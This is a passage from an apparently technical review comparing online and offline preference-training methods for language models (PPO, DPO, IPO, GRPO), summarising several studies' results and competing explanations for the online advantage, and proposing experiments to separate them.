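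The added KL penalty averages the log ratio over recorded tokens. The policy didn't generate these tokens, so the average can be far from the true KL divergence. If the data contain A and B equally often and A's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.80, the two log ratios are 1.39 and −1.39. Their average is zero, although the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.83 nats.

The probability ratio also no longer serves its original purpose, which was to correct for samples that came from the old policy. People and other models wrote these responses, so multiplying by the ratio no longer estimates the new policy's reward. The method keeps only the form of PPO's loss, with an advantage for each token and a critic. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the name PPO "somewhat imprecise" here. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that the clipped loss is not much better than DPO's on fixed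 data, but it provides little evidence about PPO as people normally run it.

### DPO from offline to online

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept DPO's loss and varied how often the response-generating model received the policy's latest weights. In the offline version, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated all the responses before training. In the online version, the generator received new weights after every update, and in the semi-online versions, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The comparison was GRPO, which was always online.

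The experiments used mathematics problems and open-ended requests from real users. For the mathematics problems, a program checked each answer, and each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For the open-ended requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with a GPT-4 judge, and the Arena-Hard score with a GPT-4o judge.

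| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
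| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The difference between online DPO and GRPO was much smaller on mathematics, and each method won one of the open-ended tests. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, which are too large to rank the methods by those scores. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough for mathematics but too unstable for the open-ended task.

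Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, instead of choosing one pair at random, also made little difference to the mathematics results, as did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. The choice of training prompts mattered far more than these changes to the loss. Online DPO trained only on the open-ended requests scored 35.0% on Math500, well below the starting model.

However, the mathematics runs have a confound. The online and semi-online versions updated the reference model along with the generator, while the offline version kept it fixed. In the Humanline ablation, a more recent comparison model produced large gains by itself, so fresh responses may not account for all of the improvement. The open-ended runs avoided this problem by keeping the reference model fixed in every version.

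Those runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, or about 47 passes over the prompts. An offline run reuses the same responses on every pass, whereas an online run generates new responses, which get new scores. Some of the 30-point gap could therefore come from repetition. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each run's best checkpoint on separate prompts, but the offline run still had fewer distinct responses to train on.

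The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the clip, since it uses one update per batch and removes the probability ratio. It shows that DPO's loss can match GRPO's unclipped policy gradient when both use fresh data, but it does not test whether the clip would have improved on either. That matters mainly for runs that take several steps per batch.

### Replaying an online run

If fresh responses help because they add missing examples, an offline run should do just as well once it has those examples. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies with 770 million parameters online and offline using the same loss, IPO, the alternative to DPO that has a bounded preference function. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement.

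Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and generally did better at the same divergence from the starting model. It did so even though its labels came from a smaller preference model fitted to the same pairs the offline runs used. The online method also received less tuning, as it ran with one fixed configuration while several were tried for the offline method.

They then saved every pair from an online run. Training on those pairs in the original order reproduces the online run, because the starting weights and the updates are the same. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline data on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, based on conversations from Chatbot Arena, it came close to online performance. Slight shuffling did not hurt performance, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the generator can lag behind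 the policy.

High-quality responses weren't enough either. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset entirely from the final online policies' responses, but a model trained on it was only slightly better than the starting model. Data that resembled the starting policy's own responses worked better. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested six altered versions of UltraFeedback and found that DPO's results depended mainly on the quality of the preferred response. Both findings could be true if quality helps only when the policy might plausibly produce the responses.

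The offline policies learned the ranking task they were trained on, ranking between 60% and 70% of the recorded pairs correctly. The online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. A lower preference loss on a fixed dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy writes.

### Comparisons that change both

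The best-known comparison of PPO and DPO changed both the loss and the data. In that 2024 study, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat ordinary DPO on dialogue, safety and programming tasks. They argued that DPO allows solutions PPO can't reach. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses in rounds and labels them with a reward model or, for programs, with test cases.

On the dialogue task, a separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so new data closed more than half of the gap. On the safety task, ordinary DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. Fresh data therefore closed the safety gap with PPO, which reached 99.6% from the same fine-tuned model, but left a large gap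 in helpfulness, where PPO scored 4.47 and iterative DPO scored −2.96.

The programming results were worse for DPO. The table shows the share of APPS programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
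| PPO without the later improvements | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO with all improvements | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO at first did much worse than iterative DPO and beat it only after careful tuning. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy raised PPO's score on introductory problems from 18.0% to 44.4%. On CodeContest, a harder set, ordinary DPO solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code, while PPO solved 22.4%. However, DPO trained there on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO trained on programs it generated itself, so DPO's failure could come from the data as easily as from the loss.

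Lanchantin and colleagues' results revise this account without refuting it. When they refreshed DPO's data every few updates instead of a few times per run, DPO matched GRPO on mathematics, where the feedback was as objective as it was for code. But they didn't test programming, and Truong and colleagues, who trained models to use search and coding tools, found that plain DPO still scored well below a version of GRPO, even with pairs from the current policy.

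*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two standard pipelines more fairly. DPO and the reward model for PPO were trained on the same preference data, and PPO used the same prompts. Across five datasets and 11 benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model scored on average 0.7 points higher with PPO than with DPO. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point.

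Changing the dataset had a much larger effect than switching from DPO to PPO. DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets, while PPO's advantage over DPO was 0.7 points. Even that advantage can't be credited to PPO's loss, because PPO still generated its own responses. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

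### Coverage as an explanation of the online advantage

According to coverage arguments, offline data lack important responses, which generating from the policy supplies. In the simplest version of these arguments, an offline run with all the data from an online run should match it. Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs are evidence against this on three of four tasks.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe how coverage can improve during on-policy training. For example, if the starting policy gives the best response a probability of 0.001, only 0.2% of sampled pairs compare it with a different response. If the first round of training raises that probability to 0.05, the share rises to 9.5%, so the policy has far more of these comparisons to learn from in the second round.

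Online DPO has a large proven advantage over offline learning under simplifying assumptions, including Bradley-Terry preferences and log probabilities that are linear in fixed features. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error. In the worst case, an offline learner that samples from the starting policy needs a number of labels proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. Online DPO needs about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided that each batch is large enough. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the offline learner needs $100\,C$ labels and online DPO needs $2.3\,C$.

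The proof assumes that every new label reflects the true preferences. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a program checks each new answer, but not the experiments by Tang and colleagues, where a model fitted to the original pairs supplied the labels. Sampling new responses also can't provide examples of responses the policy never produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a policy can already do. Xu and colleagues met this limit on APPS, where the model often failed to write any correct program, so they had to use solutions from the dataset.

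Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully designed mixture of responses, computed before training, guarantees convergence in two rounds in their setting, so generating from the current policy isn't the only remedy. If coverage is the main cause, good enough offline data should remove most of the online advantage.

### Judging a response may be easier than writing one

Swamy and colleagues ask why training on a reward model's judgements of new responses works better than training directly on the fixed dataset used to train the reward model. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than that dataset does, and generating more responses doesn't add any.

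One study separated the effect of the loss from that of the data source by using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and learned from the same comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same hyperparameters and number of updates. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

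One explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy. A reward model scores a complete summary, but a policy has to choose each word before the rest is written. On this account, a network first learns a fairly simple reward from the comparisons, and online training then searches only among policies that score well under that reward. Offline DPO has to search through all policies, including complicated ones that fit the same comparisons by accident.

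Several results fit this explanation. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the implicit rewards of a DPO policy. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is a simple task. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so the benefit of online training probably doesn't come only from having more examples.

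The account also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In one test, the policy wrote summaries of only two words, and online training raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, online training gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the human summary, in which case it can write that summary itself.

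Neither test isolates the proposed cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the gap would also shrink if poor coverage were the cause. With ROUGE-L, a reward model doesn't have access to the human summary of a new post, so its scores may be poor, and no method can gain much from poor scores. The explanation is consistent with everything Swamy and colleagues observed, but they claim only that they found the least evidence against it.

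### How sampling changes the optimum

Fresh responses may also help because they change which policy is best according to the loss. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this for IPO, whose optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y \text{ preferred to } y')\big]\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the training responses come from. Each response is worth its average win rate against that distribution, so different rivals give different values.

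Suppose responses A and B have rewards 2 and 1, a very bad response C has reward −3, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows how much IPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B.

| Share of A, B and C in the data | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Factor for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.956 | 0.922 | 1.4 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.653 | 0.444 | 8.1 |

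When most competing responses are terrible, A and B both win nearly every time, so IPO barely distinguishes between them. As the policy improves, online sampling replaces those responses with better ones, and the same loss distinguishes A from B much more sharply. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of consistent preferences. They also show that it reduces variety, and that repeated rounds can make the policy collapse onto a few responses or, if preferences form a cycle, oscillate.

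This could explain why shuffling hurt in Tang and colleagues' experiments, which used IPO. The shuffled dataset mixes comparisons from the whole run, whereas the last part of an online run compares good responses with each other. But the formula doesn't explain why offline training on the final policies' responses did so badly, since by this reasoning comparisons between good responses should have helped. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails there because it requires data that give every response some probability.

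In theory, DPO is less sensitive to the data mixture, because under the Bradley-Terry model the mixture affects its optimum only when the policy can't fit every pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example of this with three responses, unlimited labels and exact optimisation. In that example, DPO can learn the wrong ranking even though the data cover every pair, but it learns the right one if comparisons of the first two responses are common enough.

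### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. The table compares what each implies for the most relevant results.

| Result | Missing coverage | Easier judging | Changed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled online data helped little on three of four tasks (Tang and colleagues) | Contradicts it | No clear prediction | Predicted for IPO |
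| Almost no online gain on two-word summaries (Swamy and colleagues) | Predicted | Predicted | No clear prediction |
| No online gain with ROUGE-L (Swamy and colleagues) | No clear prediction | Predicted | No clear prediction |
| Online gains without any new human labels (Swamy and colleagues) | Not explained by Kim and colleagues' proof | Predicted | Possible |

A better test of coverage would repeat the shuffling experiment with DPO and add a third run that weights the saved pairs to match the mixture the final online policy produces. If missing examples are the problem, the plain shuffled run should match online training. If the changed optimum is the problem, only the weighted run should match it. If neither run does, the order of the updates must matter. The task would need short responses, because the weights for long ones would vary so much that a few pairs would dominate training.

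Changing the source of the labels would help distinguish between the other two accounts. Two online runs could generate responses in the same way. The original judge would label the responses in one run, and a reward model fitted to the original data would label those in the other. Kim and colleagues' argument implies that the original judge's labels should give a growing advantage, because each batch adds information. If easier judging accounts for most of the gain, the reward model's labels should do nearly as well. Swamy and colleagues also predict that the gap between online and offline training should disappear with enough human comparisons. In their experiments, it stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the dataset size, so testing this prediction would need far more comparisons than they had.

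To isolate the effect of clipping, each of these runs would need two counterparts that use PPO's loss and several updates per batch, one with clipping and one without. The only large-model result on fixed data, from Llama-30B, favours DPO, but the version of PPO used in that comparison never updated its old policy.
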